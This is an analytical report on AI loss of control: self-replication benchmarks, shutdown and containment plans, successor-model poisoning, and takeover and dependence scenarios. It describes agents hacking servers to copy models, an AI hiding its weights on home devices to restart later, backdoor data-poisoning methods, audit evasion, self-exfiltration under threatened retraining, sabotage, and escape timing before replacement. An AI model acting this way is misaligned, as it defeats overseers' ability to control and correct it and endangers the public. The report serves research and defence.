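AISI's RepliBench benchmark tests the steps of replication separately, including obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping access to it. In one task, the model has to pass the identity checks that financial services require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

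The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping access. An AI with a 60% chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would also have to avoid detection. In *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, eight models each tried five replication tasks in a controlled environment and succeeded in 26 of the 40 model-task pairs.

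Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether an AI agent could break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its supporting software there, and get the copy to answer questions. Claude and GPT models cannot access their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead.

| Model | Working copies, excluding refusals | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
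| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

The figures without refusals are the better measure of ability, because a misaligned AI that set out to copy itself would not refuse. Both American companies have since released stronger models.

In a separate test, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt and did not intervene again. The model copied itself to a second machine, from there to a third, and from there to a fourth. The machines were on three continents, and the sequence took 2 hours 41 minutes.

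The targets were easy. Each server had one simple flaw and no further defences, held login details that real web applications rarely expose, and had the right chips. The prompt also told the agent which server to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle is probably finding suitable machines on the real internet, which they did not test.

Like a worm, a population of AI copies grows if each copy makes more than one other before somebody removes it. If an attempt takes an hour and succeeds 6% of the time, a copy needs about 17 hours on average to make another. With an 81% success rate, it needs about an hour and a quarter. Air and colleagues contrast such speeds with the median of ten days that organisations take to detect an intruder.

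The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a simulation in which Palisade extrapolated its experimental results to an unlimited supply of targets. Opus 4.6 produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit. The simulation also appears to assume that every copy succeeds as often as Opus, whereas in the experiment Opus installed Qwen, which succeeded much less often.

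These tests measure ability, and the evidence on whether models would copy themselves unprompted is mixed. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models without telling them to replicate, and over half did so under operational pressure. In an earlier experiment cited by Air and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out in 35–80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests by the end of 2025. In 2026 it disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, though they did not copy themselves.

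### Gruetzemacher's plan for recovery

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a response plan on this distinction. A response plan is useless if recovery is impossible, so society has to prevent such cases by preparing in advance. If recovery is possible but extremely costly, responders need a plan that depends on whether the AI is working against them.

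In accidental loss of control, no system intends the outcome. For example, AI agents might react to each other faster than people can intervene, and drain a market or a power supply. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for these cases, which are automatic cut-offs that are quick to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. Cutting the connections between the agents usually ends the problem.

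In adversarial loss of control, an AI deliberately resists and adapts. Responders then escalate in stages, with higher authorities approving each one, and keep every measure in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

For both types, the response has three steps. The first is containment, which stops the AI from operating freely but does not necessarily destroy it. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI would need to operate worldwide, ordered roughly by how much harm shutting them down would do: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and electricity. The severity of the incident determines how many of these to restrict.

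| Class | Adversarial | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant restrictions on infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, AI countermeasures | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, human approval |
| 1: significant restrictions | Shutting down networks and computing, with other countries' help | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, national network segmentation |
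| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting power and production | Shutdowns across several countries |

Responders should use a class of measures only when the damage from the AI is about as large as the damage from the measures. Class 2 measures would disrupt medicine, food and water, and Gruetzemacher expects this to affect billions of people.

The next step, neutralisation, removes the AI itself. If responders lift containment before finishing it, surviving copies regain the computers and connections they need, and responders are back in the position they were in before the shutdown. An AI might prepare for this by splitting its weights across many people's home devices, with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the model when restrictions ease. Gruetzemacher concedes that such a model would run very slowly. The plan would also fail if defenders removed every copy of any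 one piece of the weights.

Responders could avoid this risk by leaving some restrictions in place indefinitely or by replacing the affected networks and computers. Gruetzemacher thinks replacement would almost certainly work, but doubts that anyone would do it unless the AI had already caused near-existential damage.

Recovery comes last and restores government, finance and supply chains. It can begin while an AI is contained but not yet gone, though this is harder. Gruetzemacher judges a recovery by its speed and by whether people can still change course afterwards. Restoring the power grid while leaving a few people in permanent control of it would be a poor recovery.

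### Three options with global reach

National measures may not be enough against an AI with copies in many countries. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice if an AI had spread worldwide and threatened a catastrophe.

Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised software that could spread to the same machines as the AI. "Digital vermin" would crowd the AI out by using up computing power, and a "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete it. He considers software more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI might lose if it had strict limits that its opponent lacked, but without them it could itself escape control. Its main advantage is that it could run on entire data centres, while its opponent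 would have to steal computing power.

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies to spread and coordinate. But the internet cannot be turned off from one place, and Vermeer finds serious obstacles to each way of shutting it down. Disabling the system that turns website names into numerical addresses looks the most feasible, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers have their headquarters in the US. But other computers store enough of this information for most lookups to work for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly. Stopping traffic between the largest networks would require control of many foreign companies. Physically disconnecting everything is infeasible, since there are more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably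 disrupt most traffic, however.

Even a successful shutdown would contain the AI without removing it. People would then have to organise the removal without the internet.

The last option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which a country would create by detonating nuclear warheads above the atmosphere to damage electronics. Each detonation produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings weaken the pulse, and data centres may be especially well shielded, so the attack might do more harm to the power grid than to the AI's computers. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for a first strike. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

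Overall, he judges that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, which makes prevention and advance planning with other countries more important. Gruetzemacher was one of the paper's two peer reviewers and draws on it heavily, so their agreement that prevention and preparation matter is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers would be.

### Deciding to shut things down

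A shutdown itself causes irreversible harm. Ransomware outages appear to have killed patients even when they disabled only one hospital and neighbouring hospitals could still take ambulances. A national shutdown would affect the neighbouring hospitals too.

Suppose a shutdown would kill 10,000 people, and an unchecked AI would kill a million. If the shutdown were certain to stop the AI, it would save lives on average if the chance that the threat was real exceeded 1%. If it worked only one time in ten because copies survived, that chance would have to exceed 10%. Leaders with weak tools therefore need to be more certain that the threat is real before using them, and Vermeer judges the tools to be weak.

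Confirming that an uncontrolled AI is behind an attack may take time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants advised the US government on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In RAND's description of the scenario, investigators attribute the attack to uncontrolled AI only after about a week. Other governments would probably want that attribution before they shut down their own networks.

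Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the plan and argues that the response should work even if both are poor. That is plausible for isolating one data centre, but the plan requires "extremely high-confidence verification" before Class 2 measures, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that such confidence may not come quickly.

Waiting for better information has value, but that doesn't settle whether to wait, because delay can also have irreversible effects. If the number of copies doubled every hour, they would fill every suitable machine they could reach in well under a week.

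Some of those machines may belong to private individuals. Class 1 measures work only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can control, and Gruetzemacher warns that this may not be true of one running on consumer devices. Air and colleagues say that models the size of Qwen3.6-27B are already small enough for high-end home computers. Closing data centres would not stop such copies, and cutting power to homes would do far more harm to the owners than to the AI's stored files. Gruetzemacher also recognises that no country could manage a widely spread AI alone, but does not work out how governments would cooperate.

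### Why stray copies might be only a nuisance

Hintze expects that a current large model would be easy to detect if it spread covertly, because storing and running it takes so much computing power. Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubt that replicating AI is an immediate real-world threat and see scale as the biggest practical obstacle.

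A thousand copies of Qwen3.5-122B would need 2,000 data-centre chips, which would cost $44–70 million a year to rent. That much computing power is hard to steal unnoticed, but it is a small fraction of what one large AI data centre has. Exact copies also do not improve, as Hintze points out, while developers and defenders keep building better models, so a copy that cannot afford further training may fall behind within months.

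Gruetzemacher allows for this case by sorting adversarial AI systems by how capable they are and how deeply they have established themselves.

| | Few footholds | Deeply established |
|---|---|---|
| **Less capable** | Nuisance: resists shutdown but is not hard to contain | Swarm: many simple agents that are hard to eradicate |
| **More capable** | Escape window: dangerous, but still dependent on a few known computers | Rogue AI: controls assets and has prepared for countermeasures |

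The nuisance argument is strong for today's models in the top-left cell, but it weakens over time because a dormant copy costs almost nothing to store and could wait until chips are cheaper. An AI could also replace its own weights with a better open-weight model, though its aims might not carry over. For a highly capable system, the most valuable period for defenders is the escape window, which could be short.

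Scattered copies that do little damage but never disappear also fit awkwardly into other classifications. A loss-of-control playbook from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) classifies scenarios by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. "Deviation" covers minor harm that is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps only with great effort and expense. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Persistent copies that do little damage are too hard to remove to count as deviation and not harmful enough for the other two categories, although they could still lead to something worse.

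### What would make the gain reversible

Defenders can rarely prove that they have deleted every copy of the AI. A more realistic way to reverse its gains is to deny any surviving copies something they need.

The most direct way to regain control is to make the stolen copy unusable. If a developer encrypts the AI's weights and keeps the keys in hardware that never releases them, a stolen copy will not run, as long as the AI cannot also take the decrypted weights from memory. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends stronger protection for weights as part of planning for loss of control.

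Developers can also slow the copying. Sending a one-terabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about two hours, but it takes more than nine days if the developer limits outgoing data to ten megabits per second. The delay gives staff time to notice the copying, and they could use records of outgoing data to work out where to look for copies.

Copies that escape still need chips to run. Cloud companies could check who rents large amounts of computing power, and governments could keep track of where advanced chips are. These checks work better against large models than against those that fit on a home computer.

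Other measures limit what a running copy can do. Gruetzemacher suggests robots that stop working unless human-controlled equipment regularly renews their authorisation, and power stations with physical off switches that no software can override. Stockpiles of food and medicine would make a shutdown less deadly, so leaders could order one sooner.

Stix and colleagues focus on AI systems still in their developers' or users' hands. They advise giving each system only the tools and permissions its task requires, and limiting its use in high-stakes settings such as critical infrastructure. They expect society eventually to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control. Either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could trigger that loss, so they think even solving alignment would not remove the danger. They recommend testing,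 monitoring and rehearsing emergency plans for as long as the state lasts.

Protecting weights does not help once a developer has published them. In some of Palisade's runs, the agents downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from their own machine. Defenders can shut down the running copies of such a model, but anyone with a powerful enough computer can start another.

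## Other gains by a misaligned AI that could be permanent

A misaligned AI could also make a lasting gain without copying itself. It could influence the models that replace it, take control of armed force, or cause deaths on a large scale. Even without an attack, it could benefit if people came to depend on AI too heavily to stop using it. The case for relying on recovery depends, for each gain, on whether anyone can rebuild the earlier state, whether the defender still has the means to do so, whether the repair would finish in time, and whether the attacker keeps the benefit meanwhile.

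### Influence over later models

Replacing a misbehaving model solves the problem only if the old model did not help make the new one. Anthropic uses existing Claude models to generate training data for later ones, write research code, monitor AI agents and assess whether new models behave as intended. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

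Each of these jobs gives a misaligned model a way to influence its successors. The model could secretly add training examples that teach its own aims, leave a hidden flaw in the code for a later model to use, or pass a successor that should have failed its safety tests. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a catalogue of such risks, calls this "successor system manipulation" and warns that poisoned data can affect several generations of models. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview lists code backdoors and poisoned training data among the ways a model could contribute to serious harm.

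Thompson's infected compiler posed a similar problem, but Wheeler's test for it would not work for AI models. The test relies on the same source code always producing the same binary. Two training runs that used data from different helper models would produce different weights even if neither had been compromised.

In the closest real case, training accidentally reinforced the OpenAI agents' habit of communicating through improvised channels. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this an incidental corruption of the training process and argues that a company can suffer such damage without any model intending it. Evidence of deliberate tampering comes from simulations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models that sabotaged code and mislabelled transcripts while working as autonomous agents.

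### Poisoned data that looks harmless

Researchers plant such tampering themselves to find out how well it could be hidden. They usually train a model to have a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on only these lists never answered in German. But another copy, trained on the same 5,000 lists mixed with 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users, answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

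Adding clean data normally weakens poison or leaves it unchanged. Here it helped because it showed the model what the German went with. In the 5,000 lists, the name Michael always appeared together with the task of continuing a list of numbers, so the model could not tell which of the two mattered. The ordinary lists showed that the task alone did not call for German. Clarke and colleagues express this in a formula for the share of the trait that the new model picks up:

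*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*))

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the two kinds resemble each other, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% after adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones. If the clean data is unrelated, the result stays at 3%.

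They also tested a more dangerous trait by training Qwen3-8B on examples of an AI gaming a grading script, each with an instruction that openly asked for this behaviour. Developers use such instructions to stop a bad habit from spreading beyond the training examples. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when the instruction was present, up from 4.3% before the training. When these examples made up a fifth of the training set and the rest were ordinary answers, the rate rose to 15.7%. This second model's rate was 4.5% under a normal instruction, so a standard safety test would have found almost nothing.

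These results come from small models, and people designed the poisoned data. The German backdoor needed about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, and it did not form when the researchers used a simpler training algorithm. The experiments show that such tampering can work, but they do not show that a model would attempt it or could succeed with a much larger successor.

### Finding and removing the tampering

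If developers discover a hidden behaviour, further training may not remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues showed that backdoors can survive safety training, and that training against them can teach a model to hide them better. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested three common remedies for models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. The remedies reduced or eliminated the misalignment on existing tests, but it could return when a prompt resembled the original training material.

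Testing from the outside does not work much better. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances, and auditors who did not know whom the models favoured could not find the loyalty. Another AI system did flag poisoned examples when it inspected the training data. That is a reason to keep the data, but this kind of inspection depends on the examples looking suspicious, which the number lists did not.

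Anthropic reports a more encouraging result. A person working with an automated auditor identified three models built to sabotage the company and did not flag either of two harmless ones. However, the test covered only five models, and the sabotage was overt. In February 2026 the company said it expected backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch", as NDTV (2026) reported.

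In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's report treats escape and undetected operation inside the company as the threats likely to be irreversible, which implies that the company could repair the damage if a model tampered with its successors. Anthropic argues in part that a model would need many attempts to do serious damage, and that monitoring would catch at least one. If monitoring has a 5% chance of catching each attempt, a model that needs 50 attempts has a 92% chance of being caught, but a model that needs only one successful batch of poisoned data has a 5% chance.

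The argument also assumes the monitoring works. thezvi objects that models in one of Anthropic's tests had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted a review.

In the best case for reversing the gain, the developer still controls its computers and can go back to a model from before the tampering and train again. But it has to know when the tampering began, and it loses everything the compromised models contributed afterwards. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes an invented scenario in which Chinese intelligence poisons a popular coding model and nobody notices for nine months. Because nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code, companies and governments have to rewrite years of software from scratch. A misaligned model that tampered with its successors would leave the same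 clean-up problem.

Developers can make such a return easier by archiving older models and human-produced data, and by recording which model wrote each example and piece of code. They can also remove the features that distinguish one source from another before mixing the data. Clarke and colleagues suggest this but have not tested it as a defence, although removing the names from every example eliminated the German backdoor in all nine settings they tried.

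Banerjee and Aarne add a fallback they call AI control. Developers may never be certain that a model is clean, so they try to detect and block its harmful actions while it runs. This applies the "assume breach" rule to the model itself. AI control limits what a compromised successor can do, but the successor can keep attempting harmful actions for as long as the developer uses it.

### Control of armed force

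Most of the recoveries in earlier sections relied on somebody with the power to enforce them. Courts ordered companies to keep stolen tokens locked, and a plan for shutting down data centres depends on their owners obeying or police forcing them to. An AI that controlled the police and the army would remove this enforcement, so the defender might know what to restore but have nobody to carry out the recovery.

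In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. He argued that fast progress makes such a lead more likely. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival would be about 1.4 times as capable if capabilities double every year, but 64 times as capable if they double every month. At the faster rate, the rival may have no time to catch up before the leader acts.

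A lead does not have to end in domination. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 but did not use that position to conquer the world. Bostrom replies that human leaders face restraints that an AI might not, including fear of failure and the need to keep many people on their side.

The writer Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that an AI takeover would not require superhuman intelligence. His argument assumed AI systems that could do any work a skilled person can do remotely.

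1. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. By the estimates he used, the computers that trained the first one could run several hundred million copies for a year.
2. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves.
3. The copies could earn money, buy more computers and increase their numbers further.
4. If they worked together against people, they could gain enough allies, property and weapons to win.

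The number of copies depends on how much computing power each one uses, and Bengio and colleagues report that developers now get better results by letting models use more computing power before answering. If each copy needed 100 times as much as Karnofsky assumed, there would still be several million copies, more than the number of people in the US armed forces.

A stronger objection is that the copies would run on machines that people own and can switch off. Karnofsky answers that AI systems that are spread through the economy could recruit human allies or fake records to obtain property that appears to belong to people. They could wait to act until they had enough places safe from shutdown. This scenario depends on large numbers of AI systems cooperating secretly for a long time.

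Recent evidence on that point is mixed. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated during the attack on Hugging Face, but they were seeking test scores and left extensive records.

Armed forces are adopting AI. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. They describe how an attacker could train an autonomous drone to work normally until it detects a particular visual marker and then malfunction.

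*Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute* (2026) recounts that the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 27 February 2026, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The essay warns that training frontier models for such purposes could itself cause misalignment, because narrow harmful training sometimes produces broader harmful behaviour. An appeals court upheld the designation in September. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A military can avoid that risk by running models that no outside company can alter, but the developer then cannot help to stop a model that turns out to be misaligned.

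Some past seizures of power have failed or been reversed. In August 1991, a coup by hardliners in the Soviet government collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not attack the Russian parliament. Countries have also freed others from foreign occupation. In each case, the people seizing power did not control everyone who had weapons, so an AI that took over one country's forces might face the same obstacle.

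Refusal is a stronger safeguard when the people or machines who could refuse decide separately. Suppose a coup needs ten units to obey, and each has an independent 30% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 97%. If all ten are drones that run the same model, they will probably all obey or all refuse, and the chance falls to about 30%.

To keep this gain reversible, governments would have to preserve some force that no AI system can direct or disable. They could keep some units under human command, with weapons that only a person can arm and communications that stay off the main network. They could also use different models in different services, so one compromised model does not control them all. These reserves cost money and may be slower in battle. A government at war, or one that fears a rival is automating faster, will find them hard to keep.

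### Mass death

Deaths from a released pathogen are permanent, but its spread may still be reversible. Health workers contained the SARS outbreak of 2003 after about 8,000 known cases, but they could not contain COVID-19.

Deaths are permanent, but the size of the population can recover from any loss short of extinction. If a tenth of the world's people died and the population then grew by 1% a year, it would return to its earlier size in about 11 years. If half died, this would take about 70 years.

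An AI might help people who want to cause such harm, or deceive others into doing work without knowing its purpose. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is evidence of uncertainty about the models' abilities, and it does not show whether a misaligned AI could cause a release by itself.

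Mirror life is the clearest example of a release that might be irreversible. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same hand for each basic type. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators recognise microbes largely by molecular shape, so they might not recognise or stop it.

In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium could infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment. They judged that creating one was at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe, and that funders refuse to support the work. Several signatories had worked towards building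 synthetic cells.

The warning led scientists and policy experts to meet in Paris and Manchester in 2025. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, but a laboratory could ignore the recommendation. Some chemists replied that overly broad restrictions would stop useful work on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and might make longer-lasting drugs. Researchers disagree about what to restrict, even when they agree that nobody should build a mirror organism.

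The spread of a mirror bacterium might be reversible, because it might find too little food to spread far and scientists might design drugs against it. But drugs would protect mainly the people who received them. Removing the organism once it had settled in soil and oceans would mean finding nearly every surviving population, which is harder than finding every copy of an AI.

The best defence is therefore to keep the organism from existing, which is feasible only while nobody can make one. Against ordinary pathogens, early detection still matters a great deal. If cases double every three days, starting containment two weeks earlier means facing about a twenty-fifth as many cases. Stocks of protective equipment and the ability to make vaccines quickly also help because they let containment start earlier.

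### Dependence that costs too much to undo

A misaligned AI might also gain lasting influence because people gradually hand their work over to it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state this way, without a sudden leap in AI abilities or any hostile act.

They argue that institutions serve people partly because institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions lose a reason to respond to what people want. Changes in one area also affect the others. For example, companies that no longer need many workers could use their wealth to lobby for laws that speed up automation, and AI-generated media could persuade voters to accept those laws.

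Suppose a hospital lets AI systems run its staffing, drug orders and diagnosis. Returning to human control would cost $5 million in the first year, and the cost grows by 30% a year as experienced staff leave and records change to suit the AI. If the hospital's board would pay at most $40 million to regain control, it can afford to do so only within the first eight years or so. If a problem emerges in the tenth year, returning to human control would cost more than the board would pay, even though nobody decided to make the change permanent. If the hospital spends enough on training to slow the growth to 15%, the board has about 15 years.

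Current evidence is mostly about how much people use AI. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, but this figure does not measure how hard it would be to stop. Operators lose manual skills when automation takes over their routine work, but there is little evidence on how much a whole society would lose by withdrawing from AI.

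The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include only feedback that makes the problem worse. They describe a society drifting towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although workers, voters and governments have often resisted or redirected new technologies. Just as a bank can fail because enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money, widespread fear of losing control to AI could provoke resistance long before the loss occurred. Jedlička calls such a sudden social break a "social singularity".

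This is a good reason to doubt that the drift would be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect that people could reverse it late, because they lose the leverage they need for opposition as they become more dependent on AI. A strike that would close a hospital where people do 90% of the work would hardly affect one where they do 5%. Jedlička's own list of social mechanisms includes lock-in and people's attachment to AI systems, both of which favour continued dependence. The expected conflict could also be destructive in itself.

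Jedlička also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, which may be the best reason for optimism. A country that automated slowly would still have people who knew how to run a bank or a ministry and could teach others, much as the Irish health services that still used paper coped best in 2021. Governments could also preserve this knowledge by keeping some offices under human management and practising a return to human management. They would have to accept lower efficiency in normal times, which is hard for any institution when its competitors do not.

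### From most to least reversible

The order depends mainly on who could still carry out the repair.

| Gain | Who could undo it | How long it might take |
|---|---|---|
| Influence over later models | The developer, using an older model and good records | Months |
| Gradual dependence | A whole society, while enough people keep the skills | Years to decades |
| Control of one country's forces | Other countries, or forces outside the AI's control | Years, if at all |
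| Control of force worldwide | Nobody, unless the AI fails by itself | Perhaps never |
| Mass death | Nobody | Never for the dead; decades for the population |

Influence over later models ranks first because one company can act alone and still controls the machines. This ranking assumes that somebody detects the tampering. Undetected tampering could lead to any of the other gains, since the compromised later models might run weapons or hospitals.

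Gradual dependence ranks lower, even though no enemy needs to hide it, because reversing it requires both agreement among many institutions and people with skills that take years to learn. Dependence can also combine with tampering. If a hospital cannot work without its AI, the staff cannot switch it off even after learning that somebody has tampered with the model.

Control of force is harder to undo because the defender no longer has the means to carry out a decision to recover. If an AI controls only one country's forces, outsiders may still be able to help. An AI that controlled every country's forces could still lose them if it broke down, which is why mass death ranks as less reversible. But survivors of a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be free to rebuild, while worldwide control by an AI could take that freedom from everyone. Worldwide control would therefore be less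 reversible than the pandemic if reversibility is measured by what people could still choose to do.

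## Whether an attacker would aim for the irreversible first

Hospitals and companies repair most of the breaches they suffer, but this suggests that the attacker's initiative matters little only if future attackers choose their targets much as past ones did. Suppose a hospital has 100 systems and could fully restore all of them after an attack except the one that holds its psychiatric notes. An intruder who picks a system at random has a 1% chance of doing permanent harm, but one who knows where the notes are and can get into that system is almost certain to do so, even though the hospital's ability to repair is the same in both cases.

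### What a record against criminals leaves out

A record of successful recoveries, however long, is evidence only about attackers like those in the record. If a group of hospitals has repaired 300 breaches in a row without a permanent loss, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of breaches by similar attackers cause one. Most of those attackers probably wanted money, and a ransomware gang earns it largely by doing damage that the victim can pay to reverse. A misaligned AI trying to escape human control would not have that reason to keep the damage reversible.

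Criminals also change their methods when victims get better at recovering. From late 2019, gangs such as Maze stole data before encrypting it and threatened to publish it. Victims with good backups could undo the encryption but not a leak, so even they had a reason to pay.

A patient attacker can take several irreplaceable things at once. Suppose the hospital holds ten collections of sensitive records. If an intruder copies one right away, the staff notice and protect the other nine. If the intruder instead spends 30 days gaining access to all ten, and staff have a 2% chance of noticing each day, the intruder has a 55% chance of getting all ten, an average of 5.5 collections. Waiting is better unless the daily chance of detection is above about 7%.

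An attacker who destroys the backups first can make a repairable loss permanent, so the defender has to guard the means of recovery as closely as anything irreplaceable.

### When success in one field is enough

Safety engineers often compare layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese, where every slice has holes but a threat gets through only if the holes line up. The "single domain" argument is that this model fails if an AI could take over by succeeding in just one field, such as hacking, biological weapons or manipulating people. Each additional field would then give the attacker another option, although extra layers within a field would still make its task harder.

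Suppose there are five such fields, and an attempt has a 1% chance of success in four of them and a 20% chance in the fifth. An attacker who picks a field at random succeeds about 5% of the time, and one who picks the weakest succeeds 20% of the time. Making the other four fields completely secure would not reduce the chance of success for an attacker who knows which field is weakest.

The law is one of the strict limits that might handicap Vermeer's hunter/killer AI. A security company's AI could not legally break into a stranger's server to delete a hostile copy, although it could ask the authorities for help.

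The argument's logic is sound because it applies only to fields where success would be enough for a takeover. The dispute is over whether any such field exists, and how capable an AI would have to be to win there. Recovery matters here because a pathogen is enough only if medicine, protective equipment and isolation all fail. Gruetzemacher wants to reduce the number of such fields by building defences on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around, and by monitoring equipment that could make pathogens. An AI would then have to rely on less certain methods, such as persuading people to help it.

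Defenders can also close many holes at once. According to *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, an attacker has to find one vulnerability while the defender has to make sure there are none, but the defender doesn't have to search for each one. For example, programmers can prove mathematically that a piece of software contains no errors of a certain kind. The essay treats this as a possible exception to its tentative main claim that a defending AI needs roughly every capability its opponent has, so weak AI cannot protect people from strong AI.

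### Steps on the way to an irreversible gain

The most practical reply to the objection is that irreplaceable things are usually hard to reach. To copy the psychiatric notes, the intruder may first have to take over several other accounts and machines, and staff who notice in time can reverse each of those steps. If the notes are eight steps away and staff have a 15% chance of detecting and stopping the intruder at each step, the intruder reaches them only 27% of the time.

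But if an attacker loses nothing by failing, it can try again. Ten independent attempts would give it a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. If staff learn enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance of success, the chance of at least one success falls to about 45%. Defenders therefore need to close the route after detecting an attempt, which OpenAI's first clean-up in July 2026 did only in part.

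### An AI that expects to be replaced

Developers replace their models often, and this may force a misaligned AI to act before it is ready. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of escaping human control if it tries now and a 30% chance if it waits a year. If there is a 90% chance that its developer will replace it within the year, waiting gives it only a 3% chance, so it does better to try now, although it will probably fail. The philosopher Toby Ord has made this argument about models that expect replacement within months. An AI might also act too early because it overestimates its abilities, or because its goal is much smaller than controlling the world.

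A failed attempt would reveal the misalignment while people could still repair the damage. But if 20 successive models each made an attempt with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64%. Early failures protect people only if developers change something after each one.

An AI that expected to be replaced would lose little by waiting if it could pass its aims to its successor. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, reported that agents pressed each other to risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, and that several volunteered and ended their runs early. Agents that put the group ahead of their own run might have less reason to hurry.

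### Whether good recovery deters an attack

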